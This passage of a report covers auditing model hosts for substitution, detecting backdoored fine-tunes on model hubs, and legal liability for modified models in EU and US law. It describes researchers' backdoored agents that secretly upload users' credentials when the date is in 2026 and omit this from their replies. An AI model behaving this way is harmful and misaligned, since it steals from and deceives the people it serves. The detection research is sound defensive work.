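Zhu and colleagues found that a harmless difference can trigger Gao's test. The test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Honest hosts also differ in more important ways. They choose their own temperature, add default instructions or penalize repetition, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore compared each host with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the claimed model. When it adjusted Gao's and Zhu's tests to accept all these configurations, neither test could detect a host that replaced 10% of its answers, at least with 200 requests.

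Their own method relies on the fact that a setting usually affects all of a host's answers, while partial substitution affects only some. It runs the claimed model on each answer and calculates how surprising the text is:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

For the token at position *t*, *s*ₜ measures how improbable the token is under the model, *H*ₜ is its expected value, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance of *s*ₜ. The method finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of all the answers average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. It then counts the answers whose *z* scores are still above 3.

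If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 honest answers would include about 0.3 of these on average. In practice, some legitimate settings produce several, so the method flags a host only when the count exceeds a limit. In the main tests, this limit was between 5 and 8.

The method's false positive rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 test settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the claimed model. In one setting with long answers, the method had at most a 7% chance of detecting the previous release, even when that release produced a quarter of the answers.

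These results depend on which configurations count as honest. The accepted ones included quantised versions, and the method rarely flagged three hosts that served a Qwen model at 4 bits (at most 0.3% of audits). A user who pays for full precision would want a narrower definition. But the method did flag a host that openly added its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

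### Resellers of well-known models

Evidence of substitution is more direct for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Most of the models they tested were closed, such as GPT-5, so they compared the resellers with official APIs rather than with published weights.

The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of these services with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven endpoints looked like a different model from the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One advertised as GPT-5 mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5, so saving money doesn't explain every mismatch. Fingerprinting was wrong in about 4% of cases when the researchers tried it on models they knew.

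In the most worrying result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers, even though the fingerprint matched the right model at all three. A user could therefore verify a model's identity and still get much worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Gao's test on hosts whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. They warn that passing the test doesn't guarantee that a host serves the published weights, and that the test can't identify the cause of any difference it detects.

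### Checks by a model's developer

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has reason to check hosts because users may blame the model when a host runs it badly. Its first verifier tested whether a host's copy of Kimi K2 could call external tools correctly. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends the host a fixed set of conversations and compares the host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's own API.

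Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company had received many reports of unexpectedly low benchmark scores, a significant portion of which were caused by wrong settings for temperature and similar parameters. It then found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts.

The new verifier first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then runs five benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults, such as errors in processing images or damage from quantisation that appears only in long answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. This is far more computing than Gao's test needs, but it gives a host more information about what to fix. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before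 release, and it plans a public leaderboard of the results.

A low score still doesn't prove that a host changed the weights. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of the popular model-serving program vLLM, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, so a host with the correct weights and an old template could score poorly. A high score doesn't prove that the weights are unchanged either, only that the model can do the tested tasks.

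Moonshot also sells access to its models, so it competes with the hosts it evaluates. Hosts and users can check the results of most of the tests because those tests are public, but the coding benchmark for agents is private.

### Hardware attestation

*DiFR* (2025) describes a method for a host that wants to prove which model it runs. The host and user agree on the weights, precision, settings and the seed that determines the random choices. The user can then recompute the answers and check whether any differences are small enough to be numerical noise. To do this, the user needs the weights and the hardware to run them.

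Hardware attestation avoids that work. The host runs the model in a protected part of the computer whose memory the host's staff cannot read or alter. When the software starts, the processor records a hash of it and signs the record with a key that the user can trace to the manufacturer. The graphics processor provides a similar record. The user's software checks the signatures and compares the records with the expected ones before sending any prompts.

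To prove which weights are in use, the attestation record has to cover the weights as well as the software. The user also needs the correct hashes, which a developer's signed manifest could supply. Even a slightly quantised copy would then fail the check because its hash would differ. If every answer had to come from the protected system, using such a copy only rarely wouldn't help the host avoid detection. But attestation shows only which model is running, so a fine-tune with a backdoor would pass if its hash was the one the user expected.

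Protection slows the model by a fairly small amount. Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's H100 processor. Protection reduced tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4% to 8% on the same type of processor.

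*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing on NVIDIA's newer B200 reduces performance by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. Their figures don't include the time needed for attestation, and they did not test whether the protection withstands attacks.

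The hardware is already available to rent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud supports protected machines with H100 processors. However, an ordinary API customer can't switch on attestation, because the host has to install the system, let users inspect the software and publish the expected hashes. In 2025, Cai and colleagues considered getting hosts to adopt it the main obstacle.

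## Why model hubs do not compare each upload with its base model

A model hub is much better placed to check a model than a hosting company's customers, who have to judge it by its answers. The hub stores fine-tunes and often their base models, so it could compare each upload with its base once for everyone who later downloads it. Hugging Face's scanners look for malware and unsafe code but do not compare uploads with their base models.

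*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that measures how far a fine-tune's weights have moved from those of its base model. The paper's results suggest that a hub could easily take this measurement but would struggle to interpret it.

### Measuring how far the weights have moved

The researchers, who work for the company Armada, built backdoored agents from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. If the system date was in 2026, the agents ran the command the user needed and a second command that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this for at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date, and their replies didn't mention the second command. On standard benchmarks, the backdoored agents scored about as well as harmless agents trained the same way.

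The proposed check uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of how much two collections of numbers differ:

D = max |F_fine-tuned(*x*) − F_base(*x*)|

F(*x*) is the share of weights in a matrix that are no larger than *x*, and D is the largest gap between the two matrices' shares at any value of *x*. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

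Suppose a base matrix contains the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. Three quarters of the base weights are at most 0.3, but only half of the fine-tuned ones are. The gap is 0.25, and no other value of *x* gives a larger one, so D is 0.25.

Real fine-tuning produces much smaller values of D. Pallakonda and colleagues calculated D from a random sample of 100,000 weights in each matrix and used the largest result as the model's drift. A hub using this method would have to sample the same positions in both models, because two independent samples of that size typically give a D of about 0.004 even if no weights have changed. One of the fine-tunes in the study had a drift of only 0.003.

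D also does not depend on the position of each weight. If training swapped two numbers in a matrix, D would still be 0 even though the model had changed. Subtracting one matrix from the other would reveal the swap.

Every fine-tune drifts from its base model, so the researchers needed to know how much drift was normal. For each model size, they trained a harmless model from the same base, with the same settings and conversations but without the poisoned half. The backdoored models had about twice as much data and trained for about twice as many steps, so the last column shows both models after the same number of steps.

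| Base model | Drift of harmless twin | Drift of backdoored model | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The backdoored model drifted further than its harmless twin in both cases. But the harmless 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so a hub couldn't apply one limit to all uploads. It would need a harmless twin for each fine-tune, or at least a good estimate of how far one would have drifted.

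Pallakonda and colleagues think a hub could do this, and they are probably right that it would have enough computing power. Their four main training runs, two of them for the twins, took at most about eight GPU-hours in total. At two hours each, a million twins would take two million GPU-hours, and larger models would take much longer.

The main difficulty is that the hub doesn't know how to make the twin. It would need the harmless part of the training data and the fine-tuner's settings, which a model card can leave out or misstate. If the hub could separate the harmless examples from the poisoned ones, it would already have found the poisoning. It could instead train the twin on similar public data, but the researchers haven't tested how closely the twin's training has to match the fine-tuner's.

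The experiment also doesn't show that drift is a sign of bad intentions. The backdoored models had learned an additional behaviour, and a model that had learned a harmless one, such as writing a log entry after each command, might have drifted just as far. The study can't rule this out because its only harmless fine-tunes were the two twins.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested another check that needs neither a base model nor a twin, which was to run the models at a very high temperature on ordinary prompts without the trigger. At the highest setting, the backdoored models ran the malicious command in 2% to 4% of cases, while the harmless twins never did in 12,000 attempts. A hub could do this fairly easily, but it would need a way to recognise a malicious command, whereas the researchers searched for the exact text of the command they had planted.

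### Finding the right base model

A hub can compare an upload with its base model only if it knows which model that is. It relies on tags that uploaders fill in, and some uploaders leave them blank or name the wrong model. Cisco says open-weight developers don't yet disclose lineage consistently.

Even a correct tag may not name the most useful model for a comparison. For example, most of the models in the Granite family tree described earlier descend from IBM's release through one of two fine-tunes. Comparing them with IBM's original would show several people's changes together, while comparing each model with its immediate parent would miss any problem already present in the parent.

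When the record is missing or doubtful, a hub could try to infer a model's ancestry. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares models' weights, while the company VAIL compares their behaviour. VAIL runs each model on the same text and reduces its response to a list of numbers, called a fingerprint.

The study used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents which models they were built from. Some were built from Alibaba's Qwen, some from NVIDIA's own models and some from Meta's Llama. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its nearest neighbours, the most similar models in a catalogue, belonged to the Qwen family. Cisco used the nearest 15 from a catalogue of 184 models, and VAIL the nearest 100 from a catalogue of 1,159.

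| Starting point of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order. If the researchers had assigned the models to the groups at random, a pattern this strong would have appeared once or twice in 100,000 attempts. Further training and renaming had therefore not erased the signs that a model was derived from Qwen.

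However, these are group averages, and a hub has to judge individual uploads. In Cisco's results, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for models made from Qwen and for models made from NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's results, one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours, while one NVIDIA-based model had 38 among its nearest 100. The study gives no error rate for identifying a single model's parent.

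Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may be why VAIL found so many Qwen neighbours for NVIDIA's models. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate. They require official documentation, a check of the actual checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis to establish that one model descends from another.

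A hub's task would often be easier than this. Many uploads are light fine-tunes of a popular model, so subtracting the right base model's weights should leave a much smaller difference than subtracting any other's. The hub could use this to check the base model named in the uploader's tag and, if the tag is wrong, try other popular models of the same size and structure. It would have more trouble with models that were heavily retrained or whose base model was never published.

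### Quantised copies, merges and unpublished bases

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies, which a hub can't usefully subtract from a full-precision base. For example, a 4-bit format might be able to store 0.03 and 0.04 but nothing in between. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318, the format stores both values as 0.03 and the change disappears. If fine-tuning instead changes a weight from 0.0349 to 0.0351, the stored value jumps from 0.03 to 0.04, which is 50 times the real change. A backdoor could survive this rounding even if the comparison no longer showed it clearly.

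Pallakonda and colleagues consider this step particularly important because whoever quantises a model can also train a backdoor into it, and the quantised copy may reach more people than the original. A hub could check many quantised copies without interpreting any weights, by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes as described earlier. A match would prove that the uploader had changed nothing else, though a mismatch could just mean that the uploader had used another version of the tool. This would be a good first check for hubs because it needs no twin or threshold.

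Merged models cause a different problem. If someone averages two fine-tunes of the same base, the difference between the merge and the base is:

ΔW_merge = ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂

The hub can calculate ΔW_merge, but it can't tell from that alone which change came from which fine-tune. It also has no training recipe for making a harmless twin, because merging involves no training. If the uploader listed the fine-tunes and their proportions, the hub could repeat the merge and then examine each fine-tune separately. Without the list, it would have to guess which of thousands of candidates were merged.

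Some models have no public base. A developer may publish only the finished model and keep the earlier checkpoints private, or train a new model on the answers of a closed one. In the second case there are no earlier weights to subtract, but the new model can still inherit problems from the closed one. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially built backdoors passed from one model to another trained on its answers.

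### No shared test set or threshold

Hubs would also need to agree on how much change is suspicious. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model if its drift is more than 1.3 times that of its twin. Their own 8B model falls below this limit after equal training, with a ratio of 1.25, so they add a second criterion based on the models' activations. This criterion separated the 8B models with a ratio of 1.20 but hardly distinguished the 4B models, whose ratio was 1.04.

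The researchers trained only one twin of each size, so they don't know how much two harmless models would differ by chance. If some harmless models drifted 1.3 times as far as others, the check would flag them too. They say their limits apply only to models trained with this recipe.

The other methods have similar gaps, because researchers tested them on few harmless models and mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves. To choose between the methods, a hub would need a shared collection of backdoored models and a much larger one of ordinary fine-tunes for translation, role-play, mathematics and many other uses.

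Someone would also have to decide what counts as a bad model. People who download an abliterated model want its refusals gone, but the same change in a model described as an Italian translator would be alarming. The hub would have to rely on the model's description, which uploaders often leave vague.

### What a 1% false positive rate means for a million uploads

Hugging Face added about 530,000 public models in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. At that rate, a million uploads take just over a year.

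Suppose 100 of those million models are poisoned, and the hub's check performs as well as the auditing agent tested by Egler and colleagues, which detected 56.2% of bad models and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. The check would find about 56 of the poisoned models and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 180 flagged models would be poisoned.

In general, if *p* is the share of models that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

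share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, as the table shows for the same check.

| Poisoned models per million | Poisoned models found | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 9,990 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5,620 | 9,900 | 36% |

Even in the last row, where one model in 100 is bad, most flags are wrong. Nobody knows how many models have poisoned weights. Düzgün's scan found malicious content in about 22 of every million GGUF repositories, none of it in the weights, so the first row may already overstate how common poisoning is.

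It is probably optimistic about the check, because the agent could read the training data, which most uploaders don't publish, and because the 1% is based on only five harmless models. If 100 models in a million are poisoned and the hub wants half its flags to be right, the check needs a false positive rate of about one in 18,000. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run the check on about 53,000 harmless models without a false alarm.

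A second check on the flagged models would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 32 poisoned models and 100 harmless ones would remain flagged. About a quarter of those flags would be correct, but the hub would have missed 68 of the 100 poisoned models. In practice, an unusual but harmless model might well trigger both checks, leaving more false alarms.

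The hub could also check only its most downloaded models. Roughly 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads, so a 1% false positive rate would produce only about 440 false alarms. The hub could add a new upload to the checks once its downloads passed a set threshold. The fake Privacy Filter would have qualified on its first day. Attackers who inflated their download counts would only cause their models to be checked sooner.

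### Who would pay and who would benefit

The calculations could be cheap. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and seven large matrices per layer, sampling 100,000 weights from each matrix would mean reading about 25 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model. The hub already stores the files, though it would have to keep old versions of base models as long as people kept uploading fine-tunes of them. Running the models costs more. The simplest audits by Egler and colleagues cost about $1 each, so auditing a million uploads would cost about $1 million.

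Human review would cost more than the audits. If a reviewer needed four hours to investigate each flag, 10,000 false alarms would take 40,000 hours, more than a year's work for 20 people. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $4 million. Including the audits, the hub would spend about $90,000 for each of the 56 poisoned models it found.

Hugging Face takes in roughly $150 million a year, according to Estrada (2026), so it could afford $5 million. But it would gain little, because public models are free to download and most of the benefit would go to the companies that use them and those companies' customers. The hub would also have to deal with complaints from honest uploaders whose models it wrongly flagged, and some of those uploaders might move to another site.

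Labeling the models that pass would also make some poisoned models look safer than they did before. In the example with 100 poisoned models, 44 would pass and carry the hub's approval.

None of the confirmed attacks described earlier used the weights, which makes the expense of comparing them even harder to justify. Checks for the methods those attacks did use are cheaper and easier to interpret, so a hub with limited money has good reason to improve them first. That priority could change quickly if someone found a widely used model with a backdoor in its weights.

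From society's point of view, it still makes sense for the hub to do some of this work. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and if a thousand want the same fine-tune, one comparison by the hub could replace a thousand. Those companies could share the cost through their subscriptions. Businesses that publish fine-tunes might also pay for an audit and supply their settings and training data, which would help with the missing twin. Hobbyists would have less reason to do so, and attackers would have no reason to.

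### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

A richer owner could make such checks more likely. NVIDIA announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an analyst at S&P Global who thinks Hugging Face probably "needs deeper pockets to scale". NVIDIA says its infrastructure and engineering can help improve "safety, model evaluation" and other parts of the platform, but it did not promise in the announcement to examine the weights of uploaded models.

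NVIDIA has the processors to run comparisons on a large scale, and it already signs the models in its own catalogue. It also has a commercial reason to keep open models trustworthy, because companies that run them need hardware. A few million dollars a year would be a very small expense for NVIDIA.

But NVIDIA would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its own models alongside those of its competitors. It describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. At current false positive rates, a hub has to use a lot of discretion in deciding which flags to act on. Competitors would have reason to worry about how NVIDIA used that discretion, unless it published the method and let outsiders repeat the tests. Axios also raises the concern that NVIDIA might steer developers towards its own products. NVIDIA has said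 that the hub will stay open to all model builders and won't require its chips.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions concern competition and may not lead to any action. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulatory clearance and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Until the deal closes, Hugging Face would have to fund any routine comparison of weights without NVIDIA as its owner.

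## Who is responsible for a modified model in EU and US law

Neither EU nor US law requires a hub to compare the models on its site with their base models. Other companies have duties that affect modified models, but few involve checking the weights before use.

Suppose a small firm downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters, trains it further on home-repair manuals and publishes the result for free on a model hub. The firm doesn't notice that the training also weakened the model's safety behaviour. A second firm builds the fine-tuned model into a paid home-repair app. A customer asks the app how to clear a drain, follows its advice to combine two cleaning products and breathes in toxic gas. The base model would have warned against combining them. The customer could blame the original developer, the fine-tuner, the hub or the app maker, and the law treats each differently.

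### How much fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. The rules for models apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They also cover providers based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

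The Act does not settle when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, try to fill this gap. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. A rough test, according to the text reproduced by PPC Land (2025), is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

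An annex to the guidelines contains a common formula for estimating that computing power:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose the original developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and the fine-tuner used 10 million. The last column assumes one NVIDIA H100 processor running at half its peak speed, as in one of the Commission's examples.

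| | Tokens | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 46 years |
| Threshold for the modifier | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 15 years |
| The home-repair fine-tune | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 16 minutes |

The threshold is 500,000 times the computing power that the fine-tuner used. The model's size, P, doesn't affect this ratio because it appears in both calculations and cancels out. In effect, a modifier has to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did to reach the threshold.

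If the fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing power the original training took and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model like this one, that threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 70,000 times what the fine-tune used.

The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* says that most people who adapt models should be able to do so without taking on a provider's duties. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describe it as mainly a rule for the future.

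However, the threshold is a poor guide to danger. Mada's backdoors took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single processor, abliteration needs no large training run, and quantisation often involves no training at all. The Commission reasonably argues that a modification above the threshold will probably change a model significantly, but a modification below it may too. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a modification below the threshold was significant. Modifiers have little reason to expect this, since the FAQ mentions no other route to becoming a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

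Merging is harder to classify. The guidelines count the computing power used to produce merged weights towards a model's cumulative total, but it is less clear whether someone who averages two fine-tunes made by other people has "used" that computing power for a modification, since the averaging itself takes almost none.

### What a provider would have to do

A modifier who crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the model is open source, the provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the model or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

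A fine-tuned model qualifies as open source only if the fine-tuner publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and redistribute them without paying. A licence that bans commercial use would not qualify, nor would one that requires very large users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences include such a requirement, so fine-tunes of Llama would probably not qualify.

The technical documentation for the authorities has to include test results, so the open-source exemption removes the only ordinary duty that concerns testing. Only providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial tests. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as the original model's training took in this example. The fine-tuner could therefore use 500,000 times as much computing power as it did, become a provider and still have no duty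 under these rules to test whether its model warns people about toxic gas.

The original developer is a provider, but its duties concern its own model, not changes others later make to it. The hub is not a provider, because the guidelines assign that role to whoever develops and uploads a model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the home-repair case, the Commission would have no obvious reason to fine anyone under the rules for models.

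### High-risk systems and Article 25

The AI Act's strictest rules for products apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A home-repair app is unlikely to be high-risk. But if the app maker used a fine-tuned model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to manage the system's risks, document it and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it.

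The provider of a high-risk system must also take measures, where appropriate, against "model poisoning", which the Act describes as the manipulation of pre-trained components. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a company to check weights from someone else. The Act doesn't specify a test or how thorough the check must be.

Article 25 transfers a provider's duties to any distributor, importer, customer or other third party that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

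Article 25 has no threshold for computing power. An employer that bought the ranking tool and replaced its model with a stranger's fine-tune could become the provider, even if the fine-tuning took 16 minutes. For modified models, this rule is much better than a compute threshold because it depends on what the change does to the product.

A company can't easily avoid these rules by describing its product vaguely. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that draft guidance from May 2026 treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable without excluding those uses.

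A fine-tuner who publishes only weights has not modified an AI system, so these transfers of duty normally wouldn't affect it. Another part of Article 25 might, because it requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs. The 2024 text exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it could require a fine-tuner to sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know. It is hard to see how this would work for anonymous downloads. In practice, the company building the high-risk system would have to contact the fine-tuner or choose another model.

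The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allowed fines for breaching this duty. It also postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a system's model could well be such a change, so a company that switches to a new fine-tune in 2028 might bring an older product under the rules.

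### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's rules for models and high-risk systems would do little to help the injured customer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, is more useful because it lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely.

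According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. DataGuidance explains that a substantial modification made through software counts as a new release of the product, so a substantial update after that date can bring an older app under the directive.

Software is now explicitly a product, however the customer receives it. The recital reproduced by Lexaris treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. The developer of an open model might therefore argue that its weights are only numbers and so count as information. That argument would not help the app maker, whose app is plainly software.

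The app maker is liable for the whole app, including components from other companies. The fine-tuner can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It might also count as a manufacturer because it substantially modified someone else's product and supplied the result. When several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any one of them.

However, the directive excludes free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The exclusion clearly covers a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune for fun. The firm in this example charged nothing, but if it published the model to attract consulting clients, a court might consider that commercial.

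Despite the exclusion, the app maker remains liable for free components in a product it sells. It might have to pay the customer and be unable to recover anything from the fine-tuner under the directive. Even when a supplier is commercial, the app maker may have agreed not to seek repayment, which the directive allows if the supplier is a small software company.

### Using the base model as evidence

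Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model could help a court decide who introduced the defect. The original developer can avoid liability by showing that its model probably didn't have the defect at release. To show this, the developer could ask both models the customer's question many times. If the base model nearly always gave the warning and the fine-tuned model rarely did, that would be good evidence against the fine-tuner.

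The fine-tuner has a corresponding defence if the harm came from a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This test is easy to apply to a car with new brakes but harder to apply to a model, because full fine-tuning can change nearly every weight. It would make more sense for courts to ask which behaviour changed. If the base model gave the same dangerous advice as the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuner could argue that the defect came from the base model.

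A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may exclude this defence. It would fail in the home-repair case, because a short set of safety questions would have revealed the missing warnings, but it could succeed for a well-hidden backdoor. As detection methods improve, the defence will become harder to use, even for companies that have never tried the new methods.

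The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for professional purposes or for data they use even partly for those purposes. This excludes some of the most plausible harm from a poisoned model. If a coding agent sent a company's passwords to a criminal, the company would have no claim under the directive.

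### Due diligence under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they add third-party components, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. This duty also covers free and open-source components whose makers have no commercial purpose.

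The Act's preamble suggests some ways to do this, depending on the risk. A manufacturer can look for the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, check whether the component gets regular security updates, search public databases of known vulnerabilities, or run additional security tests. The first three would rarely reveal much about fine-tunes from a hub, because most of them have no CE mark or regular security updates, and no database systematically lists models with bad weights. The remaining option is additional tests, but the Act doesn't specify which ones to run on a model.

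It is also uncertain whether weights alone count as a component. The Act defines software in terms of computer code, which clearly covers a loading script but may not cover a file of numbers. Excluding weights would have odd results, because a manufacturer would have to check the script that loads a coding model but not the weights that determine what code the model writes.

The duty would not have prevented the home-repair accident, because bad advice about cleaning products is not a security flaw. It is more relevant to models that leak passwords or write vulnerable code. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026. The due diligence duty applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses begin to apply.

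A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Tests that become normal under one law could therefore become normal under the other.

### Federal and state law in the United States

No general US federal statute requires anyone to test a modified model before publishing it or building it into a product. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, recognised that people can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning and then distribute the result freely. But it found too little evidence to decide whether restrictions on open models were justified. It recommended that the government monitor the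 risks, encourage standards and compel audits "if appropriate". These recommendations created no legal duties.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A fine-tuner that falsely claims to have tested a model's safety could therefore be breaking the law. Publishing the model with no safety claim would carry less legal risk, which gives careless fine-tuners a reason to write short model cards.

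States have gone further, but mostly for the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, targets similar companies. In this example, the original training used less than a hundredth of California's threshold, and the fine-tune used about one 200-millionth of it.

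These laws are meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable models, so it makes sense that they don't cover small firms. An audit law with the same definitions would also exclude nearly everyone who modifies a model, however dangerous a particular fine-tune was.

Two less prominent California laws do apply to modifiers. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it, as a developer. It applies even if the system is free. A truthful summary would help an app maker decide what to test, but the law doesn't require the fine-tuner to test anything.

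The other law, AB 316, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The fine-tuner and the app maker could still argue that they were careful or that someone else was to blame.

### Negligence and contract

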